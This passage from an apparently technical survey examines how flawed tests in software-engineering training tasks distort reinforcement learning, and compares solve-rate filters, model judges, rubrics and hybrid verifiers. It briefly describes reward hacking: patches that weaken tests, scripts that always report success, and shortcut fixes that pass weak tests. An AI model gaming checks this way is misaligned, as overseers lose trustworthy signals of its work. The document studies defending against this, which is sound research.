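A better way to tell a flawed task from a hard one is to remove the suspected flaw and run the task again. Zhang and colleagues did this for SWE-Gym tasks with over-strict tests by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Their model then solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task from the moto library, adding a single sentence raised its score from zero to seven out of eight. Extra information can also make a sound task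 easier, so removing flaws doesn't explain the whole gain. The average also covers only the 184 of 588 attempted repairs that passed a second audit.

### Filtering by solve rate

Many developers drop tasks that a model always or never solves, without first diagnosing them. Fu and colleagues did this with OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python tasks that cost $891,000 to build. As in SWE-Universe, the tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, and a model checks for scripts that fake the result, for example by always reporting success.

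They then had GLM-4.7, an openly available model, attempt every task four times, and kept only the successful attempts at tasks it solved once or twice. This left about 13,000 attempts from roughly 9,000 tasks. Sampling and selection cost another $576,000, or about $13 per task if all of it was spent on OpenSWE. Having a model read a task costs about a cent, though the $576,000 also covered the recorded attempts used as training data.

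Fu and colleagues argue that unsolvable and trivial tasks teach a model little. In their unsolvable example, the issue specifies a check of a full commit hash (the identifier of a saved version of the code), but only the first seven characters pass the test. In their trivial example, the issue names the file and the text to change. In reinforcement learning, both kinds of task also leave the policy with no difference in reward to learn from. Before its reinforcement learning runs, the Qwen team removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.

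Solve rates give some indication of which tasks are flawed. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found over-strict tests in 74% of the tasks their model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. *The Verification Horizon* also reports many more low-quality tasks among the unsolved ones in SWE-rebench.

But a solve-rate filter mostly removes the flawed tasks that do the least harm. Zhang and colleagues' sample had 142 tasks with over-strict tests. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 57 of these and leave 85 in the training set. In training, those 57 accounted for only 4% of the groups of attempts at flawed tasks that the policy could learn from.

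The filter is worse at finding weak tests, because a test that accepts wrong patches raises the solve rate and can make a task look suitable. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 26% of the distinct passing patches they examined were wrong. The share was between 19% and 36% whether the model had solved the task once or eight times, so the solve rate gave almost no indication of whether passing patches were wrong.

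Solve-rate filters also discard sound tasks that are hard. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts. Zhang and colleagues' audited collection includes 138 tasks that their model never solved but whose tests passed the audit. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark built on software that runs AI models for users, had nine tasks that no model had solved when reviewers examined them, and models later solved four of these. Repeated failure is a better reason to inspect a task than to delete it. OpenAI used it this way when choosing tasks for its audit.

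### Trying patches other than the reference fix

Running the tests before and after the fix covers only the old code and the reference fix, so this check misses tests that are too strict or too weak. A task from the image library Pillow passes the check although its test verifies almost nothing. The issue reports that a function for inverting images crashes on pure black-and-white ones, and it asks for an image with every pixel flipped. The test calls the function and ignores the result. It fails on the old code because of the crash and passes with the reference fix, but it would also pass if the function returned the image unchanged. SWE-Universe's detector looks for scripts that don't execute the code, so it would probably accept this test.

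Liu and colleagues therefore had a model agent write two kinds of new patches for the 17,861 tasks that had passed their first check. The first kind is a plausible but wrong patch, such as a shortcut that handles only the reported case. If it passes the tests, they are too weak. The second is a correct patch that differs from the reference fix. If it fails, the tests are too strict. The agent scores both kinds with the program that calculates the reward in training.

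| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as it was | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Accepted after the agent added a missing requirement to the issue | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Rejected: weak tests | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Rejected: over-strict tests | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Rejected: tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Rejected: reference fix does not fully resolve the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other, mostly errors by the judge | 56 | 0.3% |

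More than half of the tasks that passed the standard check failed this one. The largest group of failed tasks had weak tests, which screening graders often aren't asked to find. None of the seven problem codes in SWE-rebench V2 covers weak tests. The agent found them in 1,155 (22%) of the 5,308 SWE-rebench V2 tasks that reached this stage.

Running a patch shows whether it passes the tests, but someone still has to judge whether it should. In a task from the hardware design library Amaranth, the agent had to rename a class from EnumMeta to EnumType to match a change in Python. It added EnumType as a second name for the existing class, and the patch passed. Liu and colleagues count this patch as wrong because the class keeps its old name, but a programmer could use the new name without trouble, so the maintainers might have accepted it. The agent also wrote its own account of each experiment,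 and nobody reran the patches independently.

Running tasks may help less in finding over-strict tests than its supporters expect. Zhang and colleagues counted a test as over-strict only if it had rejected an alternative fix that a model considered reasonable. Claude Opus 5.5's initial judgment, made from reading alone, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 95%. Those models also helped decide the final verdicts, which explains some of the agreement. The agreement still suggests that a strong model can find most over-strict tests without running anything, at far lower cost.

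Weak tests are harder to find by reading, because the reader has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass. An agent that can run patches against the tests has an advantage because it can check whether a wrong one passes, but it can never prove that a test is strong enough. It tries a few patches per task, while a policy in training may make dozens of attempts and find a shortcut that the agent missed.

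## The case for scoring patches with tests and a model judge together

No check before training can catch every faulty test, so some researchers accept imperfect tests and add a reward grader, often called a judge, to score each patch. If the tests let a wrong patch through, the judge may still give it a low score. On this view, developers can keep many tasks that a screening grader would discard.

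Tests and judges rely on different evidence. A test runs the code, so it shows what a patch does, however convincing the patch looks, but only on the inputs it covers. If five patches pass every test, the results give no reason to prefer one of them. A judge reads the issue and the patch, so it can consider cases that no test covers, and its score can separate patches that pass the same tests. It also needs no working software environment, but it predicts what the code will do instead of observing it. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests as fairly robust but limited to a small part of what the user wants, and judges as closer to the user's intent but increasingly easy to exploit as the policy improves.

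A hybrid verifier combines the two scores, either to select which of many attempts to submit or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence so far comes from selection.

### Tests written for the occasion

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues trained an early judge to choose among a model's attempts. With its help, their model solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Verified. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined such a judge with tests. A verifier that picks a patch to submit can't use the benchmark's hidden tests, so Jain and Singh's team trained a second agent to write new ones.

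This testing agent is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 2,203 recorded sessions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. It explores the repository, looks at the existing tests and writes a script of ten new ones that cover the bug and some unusual inputs. A patch's test score is the number of new tests it passes, or 0 if it passes fewer of the project's existing tests than the best attempt does.

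The judge is a smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. It reads the issue, the final patch and the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its commands. It then answers YES or NO to whether the patch is correct, and its score is the relative probability of YES:

judge score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The hybrid verifier adds the two scores, but only for the *n* patches that the judge rates highest:

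hybrid score = test score + judge score, if the patch is among the judge's top *n*; otherwise −∞

The judge score is at most 1, so a high score can't make up for even one extra failed test. It breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. The judge can also rule out a patch, no matter how many tests the patch passes.

Suppose a model makes four attempts, all of which pass the existing tests, and *n* is 3. Only patch B is correct.

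| Patch | New tests passed | Judge score | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 6 | 0.92 | 6.92 |
| B (correct) | 9 | 0.81 | 9.81 |
| C (wrong) | 9 | 0.58 | 9.58 |
| D (wrong) | 10 | 0.15 | −∞ |

The tests alone would select D, perhaps because one of them expects the wrong output, and the judge alone would select A. The hybrid verifier excludes D because of its low judge score, then ranks B above A on tests and above C on the judge score.

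Jain and colleagues had their model attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. At least one attempt succeeded on 64.4% of the tasks, so a perfect selector would reach that figure. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved.

| Method | Tasks solved | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
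| Judge alone, 26 attempts | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests alone, 26 attempts | 43.7% | 31% |
| Hybrid, 26 attempts | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selection, 26 attempts | 64.4% | 100% |

With tests alone or a model judge alone, results soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. The hybrid verifier, which combines the two, reached 49.4% with 16 attempts, and its score was still rising at 26.

More than half of the combined method's advantage over the judge alone came from tests the project already had. Adding only those tests to the judge raised the result from about 43% to 47.4%, and the newly written tests added another 3.6 points. Letting the judge exclude patches was worth 1.2 points.

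The new tests were often uninformative. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of them gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. Many passed on the unrepaired code or failed on the correct fix. On a few tasks, up to 10% were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. The judge also had a weakness: it relied partly on the agent's account of its work.

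More tests can still be a better use of computing time than more attempts. In one comparison, going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. Judges that read whole attempts also need a lot of computation. *LatentSift* (2026) replaces the judge in the first stage of such a hybrid with a filter that needs less. With 16 attempts from each of three agents, it matched or beat the existing hybrid while using 49% to 62% fewer tokens for verification.

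### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

A judge that selects patches well can still be a poor source of reward, because selection depends only on which patch ranks first, while in reinforcement learning every score affects training. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained with two judges that were almost equally good at selection. One run improved steadily and the other collapsed.

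For example, suppose two judges score the same four attempts, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average of the same judge's other three scores.

| Attempt | Judge A's score | Advantage | Judge B's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch 1 | 0.9 | +0.50 | 0.9 | +0.37 |
| Correct patch 2 | 0.8 | +0.37 | 0.2 | −0.57 |
| Wrong patch 1 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.23 |
| Wrong patch 2 | 0.1 | −0.57 | 0.6 | −0.03 |

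Both judges would select correct patch 1 for submission. But training on judge B's scores would push the policy away from the other correct patch and toward a wrong one.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the example, judge A scores the correct patch higher in all four pairs of correct and wrong patches, so its AUC is 1. Judge B does so in two of the four, so its AUC is 0.5.

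Calibration concerns whether the scores can be read as probabilities. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sort attempts into ten bands by score and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bands of (share of attempts in the band) × |share correct − average score|

A lower ECE means better calibration. If a band has an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of its attempts are correct, its gap is 0.3. If that band holds a fifth of all attempts, it adds 0.06 to the ECE.

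The two judges in the actual experiment improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The judge that trained well had an AUC of 0.764 and an ECE of 0.077, while the one that failed had an AUC of 0.669 and an ECE of 0.210. These AUCs mean that the first judge ranked the wrong attempt higher in 24% of pairs, and the second in 33%.

This experiment can't separate the effect of AUC from that of calibration, because the second judge was worse on both. The judges were also trained on different sets of 20,000 attempts. The better judge's set had two successes for every failure and came from several models and task collections. The second judge's set had one success for every four failures and contained only Claude's attempts at SWE-rebench tasks.

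The case for calibration is weaker than the case for AUC. Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that a calibrated judge adds no systematic bias to training, but this does not hold in general. If half of all attempts are correct, a judge that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet the policy learns nothing from it. Some calibration errors are also harmless. If a judge scores every attempt 0.2 too high, comparing attempts with one another cancels the error.

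Their AUC is also limited because it pools all 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so a judge can score well partly by recognising which tasks are easy. That ability doesn't help in training, which compares attempts at the same task. On one model's attempts, Pan and colleagues' older judge had nearly the same AUC as the final SWE-RM judge (0.776 against 0.783), but the patches it selected solved 51.2% of tasks, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM. AUC calculated separately for each task would better indicate how useful a judge is for training.

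### The SWE-RM judge

For the final judge, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and two other collections. They removed unusable attempts and used the tasks' fail-to-pass tests to label the remaining attempts, about 100,000, as successes or failures. The judge has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which limits the compute needed to run it. Like the R2E-Gym judge, it reads the record of an attempt and the patch, and its score is the relative probability it assigns to YES.

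Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes selected worse patches when they had more to choose from, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones. Judges trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally selected better patches when they had more to choose from. More training data also improved calibration, with the ECE falling from 0.481 with 500 training examples to 0.067 with 100,000.

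The amount of text the judge could read also mattered. Earlier judges handled about 32,000 tokens, and at that length the new judge could score only 12.5% of one strong model's attempts. With room for 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the attempts it selected solved 74.4% of tasks instead of 67.4%.

Choosing among 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, without any tests, the finished judge raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. A selector based on generated tests reached 54.6% and 67.6% on the same attempts. A good enough judge can therefore select better than generated tests do, although in R2E-Gym the two were about equal.

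### Reinforcement learning with both signals

Shum and colleagues then used the judge in reinforcement learning, together with the tasks' own tests. The combined reward depends on how the attempt ended:

- 1 + judge score, if the patch passes the tests
- 0 + judge score, if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- −0.5 + judge score, if the agent does not finish

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 attempts per task. On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward led to a success rate of 54.8%, against 51.8% with tests only. With the judge only, the model improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. They also tested the trained models on four other benchmarks:

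| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward scored highest on all four, 1.2 to 2.4 points above the better single signal. These differences are small, and each reward has only one training curve, so another run might narrow or widen them. But the results agree across five benchmarks, so the benefit is probably real. The poor judge hurt results far more than the good one helped, which makes choosing a bad judge the larger risk.

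These results do not show that a judge can replace screening. Shum and colleagues trained on a curated set of tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with the very easy and very hard ones removed. They also did not compare their method with training on tasks that a screening grader had approved.

The formula limits how much the judge can correct. Every patch that passes the tests earns at least 1, and every patch that fails them earns at most 1, so the judge can never rank a failing patch above a passing one. For example, four attempts at a task whose test requires an exact warning message might all fix the issue and get a judge score of 0.9, while only one happens to use the required words. The rewards are then 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The passing attempt has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has −1/3, the same as without the judge, so training still favours the required wording.

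The judge helps more when the tests are weak. Suppose a correct patch and a wrong one both pass the tests, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.2. Two other attempts fail the tests, and the judge scores each 0.2. With tests only, both passing patches have an advantage of 0.67. With the combined reward, the correct patch's advantage rises to 1.37 and the wrong one's falls to 0.43. Training still reinforces the wrong patch, but less than the correct one.

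With the combined reward, the policy also learns from tasks on which every attempt fails the tests, because the judge's scores still differ between attempts. This could make a task useful for training even when its over-strict tests reject every correct fix, but the judge is then the only source of reward, and the tests can't correct its mistakes.

### Criteria written after reading the repository

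A judge that answers only YES or NO gives no reasons, so a developer cannot easily tell why it prefers one patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent write a checklist for each task instead. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, reads the issue and explores the repository, but it can't see the reference fix or the hidden tests. Its criteria fall into four groups:

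- **File change:** whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary.
- **Specification:** whether the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** whether the patch avoids cheating, such as weakening tests, and unnecessary changes elsewhere.
- **Runtime:** whether the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model, GPT-5, reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not met. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. GPT-5 does not see the record of the attempt, so the agent's reasoning can't affect the score.

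The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by selecting from 16 attempts by each of two Qwen models.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 judging the patch without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
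| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist did best with both models. It also cost less than writing tests, at about $0.29 per task for 16 attempts compared with $0.52. When Claude wrote the criteria from the issue alone, without reading the repository, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. The choice of model to write the checklist mattered more, as Qwen3-Coder reached about 54% with checklists by leading models but only about 43% with those by Qwen3-32B.

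The checklist scores predicted whether Qwen3-32B's patches would pass the hidden tests with an AUC of 0.886. That is higher than the SWE-RM judge's figures, but the comparison is unreliable because the attempts came from different models, and a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to spot.

A checklist, unlike a YES/NO score, shows what the judge adds to the tests. In the task matplotlib-26291, saving a figure that contains a small inset plot crashes the program under one layout setting. One patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. It passed the hidden tests, but the layout then ignored the inset, so the saved figure could come out wrong. The checklist required the inset to keep its proper size and position, and the patch got a low score.

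The same checklist also specifies which variable the fix should set, and in which function, although a different fix could work just as well. Checklists can therefore be too strict in the same way as tests. Even the human reference fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists, mostly because the criteria were too specific about where to make the change.

Raghavendra and colleagues tried the checklist only for selecting patches and left its use as a training reward to future work. In an additional experiment, the checklist and agent-written tests together selected better patches than either did alone.

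### How well agents write tests

Hybrid selectors depend on tests that an agent writes without seeing the answer. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 19 models write such tests. Given a task's instructions and environment, each model writes a program that must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then run the program on hidden examples, which include alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool it.

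Of the 222 tasks, 47 come from SWE-bench Verified, and the others involve tool calls or changes to an application's data. On the 47 coding tasks, the models' programs rejected 90.6% of invalid patches on average but accepted only 40.2% of valid ones. Kimi K3's programs did best, accepting 79.5% of valid patches and rejecting 97.5% of invalid ones, and GPT-6 Astra's did almost as well. Programs by 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the patches designed to fool them. But some of these programs also rejected nearly all valid patches, so a test of resistance to cheating is of little use unless it also checks that correct work passes.

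For the task django-11734, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The instructions contain no such rule, and the reference fix changes a file with that name. GPT-6 Astra tested its program on a patch it judged correct, but that patch changed a different file, so the test did not reveal the mistake.

Such failures may hurt a hybrid verifier less than one would expect from the averages. For nine models that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, 88% to 96% of wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected everything. If a program rejects every attempt at a task, all the test scores are equal and the ranking depends only on the judge, so the result is no worse than with no tests. A program that rejects only some correct solutions is more harmful because it can cause a correct patch to rank below a wrong one.

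These harmful programs seem to be less common. GPT-6 Astra wrote four sets of 222 programs. In each set, 69 to 76 programs accepted no valid solution, 123 to 135 accepted all of them, and only 16 to 23 accepted some but not others. The figures cover all kinds of task and one strong model, so harmful programs may be more common for coding tasks or weaker models.

### Whether the two signals make different mistakes

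A hybrid verifier protects against a mistake only if at least one of its signals judges that patch correctly. Suppose the tests and the judge each approve 20% of wrong patches. Both approve only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they make the same mistakes, in which case the second signal adds no protection. In the earlier example with four patches, the hybrid verifier chose correctly because the new tests caught the error in patch A. If the testing agent had misread the issue in the same way as the agent that wrote A, the patch might have passed all ten tests and received the highest hybrid score, 10.92.

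The selection results suggest that the tests and the judge make different mistakes often enough for combining them to help. In R2E-Gym, the judge alone added 8.4 points to the single-attempt result, the tests alone added 9.3, and the two together added 16.6, almost the sum of the separate gains. If both had ranked the same wrong patches highest, combining them would have gained little over using either alone. But these figures don't measure how often both were wrong about the same patch, because the hybrid verifier can choose a patch that neither ranks first.

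More direct evidence comes from patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the failed criteria in a subset of 100 tasks. It rated 54% of these criteria as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case, and 46% as unhelpful, for example because they demanded one particular fix. The judge therefore finds faults that tests miss, but nearly half of its extra objections have little value. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The review covered only patches that passed the tests, so it doesn't show whether a checklist can recognise correct patches that over-strict tests reject.

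Tests and model judges may also make the same mistakes. The judges in R2E-Gym and SWE-RM learned from test results which patches are correct, so they could learn the tests' errors too. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, which they say usually have over-strict tests or vague descriptions. They expect a large and varied collection to average out the remaining errors.

That is plausible for over-strict tests, because the exact wording required in one project doesn't help predict success in another. It is less plausible for weak tests, many of which accept a patch that handles only the case in the issue. The training data for a judge trained on their results would repeatedly label the same kind of incomplete patch as correct. The judge may then approve such patches too, even though these are the cases where a second check is most needed.

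The standard evaluation can't settle this, because it treats the benchmark's hidden tests as correct. When a judge marks down one of the wrong patches that Yu and colleagues' stronger tests exposed, the evaluation counts that correct decision as a mistake. The *Veritas* (2026) system writes checking programs from the task alone, but its evaluation also compares their verdicts with those of the benchmark's own tests. A fairer test would run a judge on the wrong patches that stronger tests have exposed and count how many it approves, as the benchmark's tests did. None of these studies reports such a count.

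## Whether screened data trains better models

Developers screen tasks to get a better model, so a filter's agreement with human labels matters only if it helps them do that. Some flaws may harm training more than others, so a filter that misses many flawed tasks could still help if it removes the most harmful ones, while one that matches the labels closely could make little difference if the flaws it finds do little damage. The most direct test is to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered tasks and compare the results.

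### Fine-tuning on filtered tasks

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports such a test of ExLabel, the grader that learns lessons from labelled tasks. The researchers drew 5,000 tasks at random from SWE-rebench and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt them. Each of six filters, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, then discarded every task it judged to have an unclear issue or inadequate tests. For each filter, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the successful attempts at the tasks that filter kept. Before this training, the model solved 2.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

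| Filter | Tasks kept | Successful attempts kept | SWE-bench Verified after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Luna alone | 2,860 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Claude Code | 2,535 | 1,330 | 55.6% |
| Codex | 2,529 | 1,361 | 57.4% |
| SPICE | 876 | 582 | 57.6% |
| Luna with three similar labelled tasks | 2,752 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| ExLabel | 1,724 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

ExLabel's reported relative gains are 14.5% over the next-best filter and 21.7% over no filter. These equal 8.4 and 11.8 percentage points, or 42 and 59 more tasks solved out of 500.

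On 500 tasks, two equally good models could easily score 3 points apart by chance, but rarely 8. The other five filters all gave results within 3.4 points of the unfiltered result, so they may have had no effect. Only one result is reported per filter, so it is unclear how much the score would vary if the same training were repeated.

The comparisons did not use equal amounts of data. ExLabel's model trained on fewer than half as many attempts as the model trained on unfiltered data, with the same limit of three passes, so extra training can't explain its lead. But SPICE's model trained on only 582 attempts and might have done better with more. Training on 1,087 randomly chosen attempts would have shown whether a smaller set helps by itself.

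The tasks ExLabel kept were also easier for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 63 successful attempts per 100 tasks kept and 37 per 100 discarded. This difference could come from removing over-strict tests or from removing hard tasks. Easier tasks probably don't fully explain the gain of the model trained on ExLabel's selection, because SPICE also kept easier tasks (66 against 42) and its model gained far less.

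The model learned only from successful attempts, so tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash never solved added no training data with or without a filter. ExLabel's gain must therefore come from removing 1,222 successful attempts. Some of these may have passed an over-strict test by guessing or remembering the required wording, and imitating them could teach a model to add details nobody asked for. The researchers do not report what was wrong with the removed attempts, so this explanation is untested.

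Testing on SWE-bench Verified may favour ExLabel. ExLabel's lessons came partly from human labels on SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI used the same labels to select SWE-bench Verified. The trained model never saw the lessons, so it could not have learned solutions from them. But ExLabel may have kept the SWE-rebench tasks that most resemble SWE-bench Verified, which would raise scores on that benchmark more than on others. The filter that showed Luna three similar labelled tasks used the same labels and reached only 57.8%, so access to the labels was not enough to produce the gain. A benchmark built from other projects would be a better test.

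### Whether agreement with the labels predicted the results

ExLabel agreed best with the human labels, and the data it selected produced the best model. The worst model came from the selections of Luna on its own, which caught the fewest flawed Python tests. Among the other graders, agreement with the human labels poorly predicted how well the trained model would perform. SPICE caught 50 of the 56 flawed Python tests in the SWE-TQ exam and Luna with three similar tasks caught 7, yet the models trained on their selections scored 0.2 points apart.

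The filters may also behave differently on a real training collection. Luna alone flagged 9% of the Python issues and 4% of the Python tests in SWE-TQ, but it discarded 43% of the tasks in the SWE-rebench sample. The gap may arise because SWE-rebench contains vaguer issues, or because SWE-TQ leaves out every task on which the raters disagreed. Either way, a filter's score on SWE-TQ is a poor guide to which tasks it will remove from a collection like SWE-rebench.

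*SWE-rebench V2* includes no reinforcement learning on its data and leaves the comparison of filtered and unfiltered tasks to future work. A convincing multilingual run at that scale would need much more infrastructure, according to the paper. It suggests starting with the tasks that its diagnostic codes mark as clean and adding the noisier ones later, with partial credit, but does not test this.

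### What training on 800,000 tasks achieved

The Qwen team trained several models on *SWE-Universe*, even though it had found ambiguous descriptions and mismatched tests in the collection. Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted the tasks using five agent programs. The team kept 500,000 attempts that passed both the task's script and an in-house quality filter, then trained a Qwen3-Next model on them. The model's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

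In a separate reinforcement learning run that used the script's verdict as the reward, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The team also applied its method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The team gives no earlier score for that model, so the size of the gain is unknown.

A collection with many imperfect tasks can evidently train much better models. It is unclear whether screening contributed, because the team did not train a model without its quality and difficulty filters. The results also do not show that 800,000 tasks were necessary, because the team plotted scores against training steps and did not compare collections of different sizes.

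### Why screening errors cost different amounts

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task whose test requires an error message that nobody could guess. All eight score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the only harm is wasted computing time. Some algorithms divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards, but Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that a group of attempts with the same reward still gives no learning signal. Other algorithms leave such groups out of the update, but only after the attempts have run.

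Other flaws push the policy in the wrong direction:

| Eight attempts at one task | Advantage of those that pass | Advantage of those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible test: none pass | – | 0 |
| Over-strict test: eight correct fixes, one with the required wording | +1 | −0.14 |
| Weak test: two correct and three wrong fixes pass, three wrong ones fail | +0.43 | −0.71 |

Training with the over-strict test discourages seven correct fixes, while training with the weak test rewards three wrong fixes as much as the two correct ones. A screening grader does more harm by failing to flag one of these tasks than by failing to flag an impossible task, although all three misses lower its recall equally.

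Wrongly discarding a task does little harm if another sound task can replace it. It does more harm when a filter keeps discarding the same kind of task, such as those in a rare programming language or those that are hard but fair. In the ExLabel experiment, SPICE discarded 82% of the tasks, and the model trained on the rest still did at least as well as the one trained on the unfiltered set.

These costs determine how suspicious a grader should be. If keeping a flawed task does nine times as much harm as losing a sound one, a developer should discard any task with more than a 10% chance of being flawed:

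discard if probability of a flaw > cost of losing a sound task / (cost of losing a sound task + cost of keeping a flawed one)

If both kinds of filtering error are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. None of these studies measures the harm, so developers who choose a filter for its precision or F1 are guessing how harmful each kind is.

### Random errors in the reward

Several teams have deliberately corrupted rewards to see how much error training can tolerate. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They flipped the test verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

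| Wrong code rewarded | Correct code rejected | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

*J* is the share of correct attempts that earn the reward minus the share of wrong attempts that do. At 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. When *J* was negative, wrong code was more likely than correct code to earn the reward, and the model unlearned almost everything. The model improved whenever *J* was positive, even when the checker rejected 70% of its correct programs.

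Rejecting correct code did less harm than rewarding wrong code, although *J* was 0.3 in both cases. An equation that Rad and colleagues derive suggests why. If *p* is the share of wrong attempts at a task, then

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At the start, about 87% of attempts are wrong. If the checker rejects 70% of correct code, few attempts earn a reward, σ is about 0.19 and *J*/σ is about 1.6. If it instead rewards 70% of wrong code, σ is about 0.44 and *J*/σ is about 0.7, so learning starts less than half as fast. Once most attempts are correct, the order reverses, and rejecting correct code slows learning more than rewarding wrong code.

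Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the pattern of errors matters too. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short, basic Python problems from MBPP. In one series of runs, they reversed the test results for every attempt in some groups. Average scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell sharply at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger.

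Reversing the results of a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to a fraction *q* of groups, the average signal is (1 − 2*q*) times the clean one, so reversing 20% of groups leaves 60% of the signal, still in the right direction. Errors that affected attempts separately did more damage because they distorted the comparison within a group. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854.

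Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model judge that predicted each result. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, in one run each. SWE-RM's training runs also had much worse results with a poor judge than with a good one.

### Errors that repeat

Random errors partly cancel out when the policy returns to a task, but a faulty test makes the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues did not test the effect of such repeated errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did so using naturally weak tests. (This is not the Zhang of the SWE-Gym audit.) One set of runs rewarded programs that passed MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a larger set of about 105 per task. The tasks, random seeds and computing time were the same. Zhang then used the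 larger set to score both groups of models on held-out problems.

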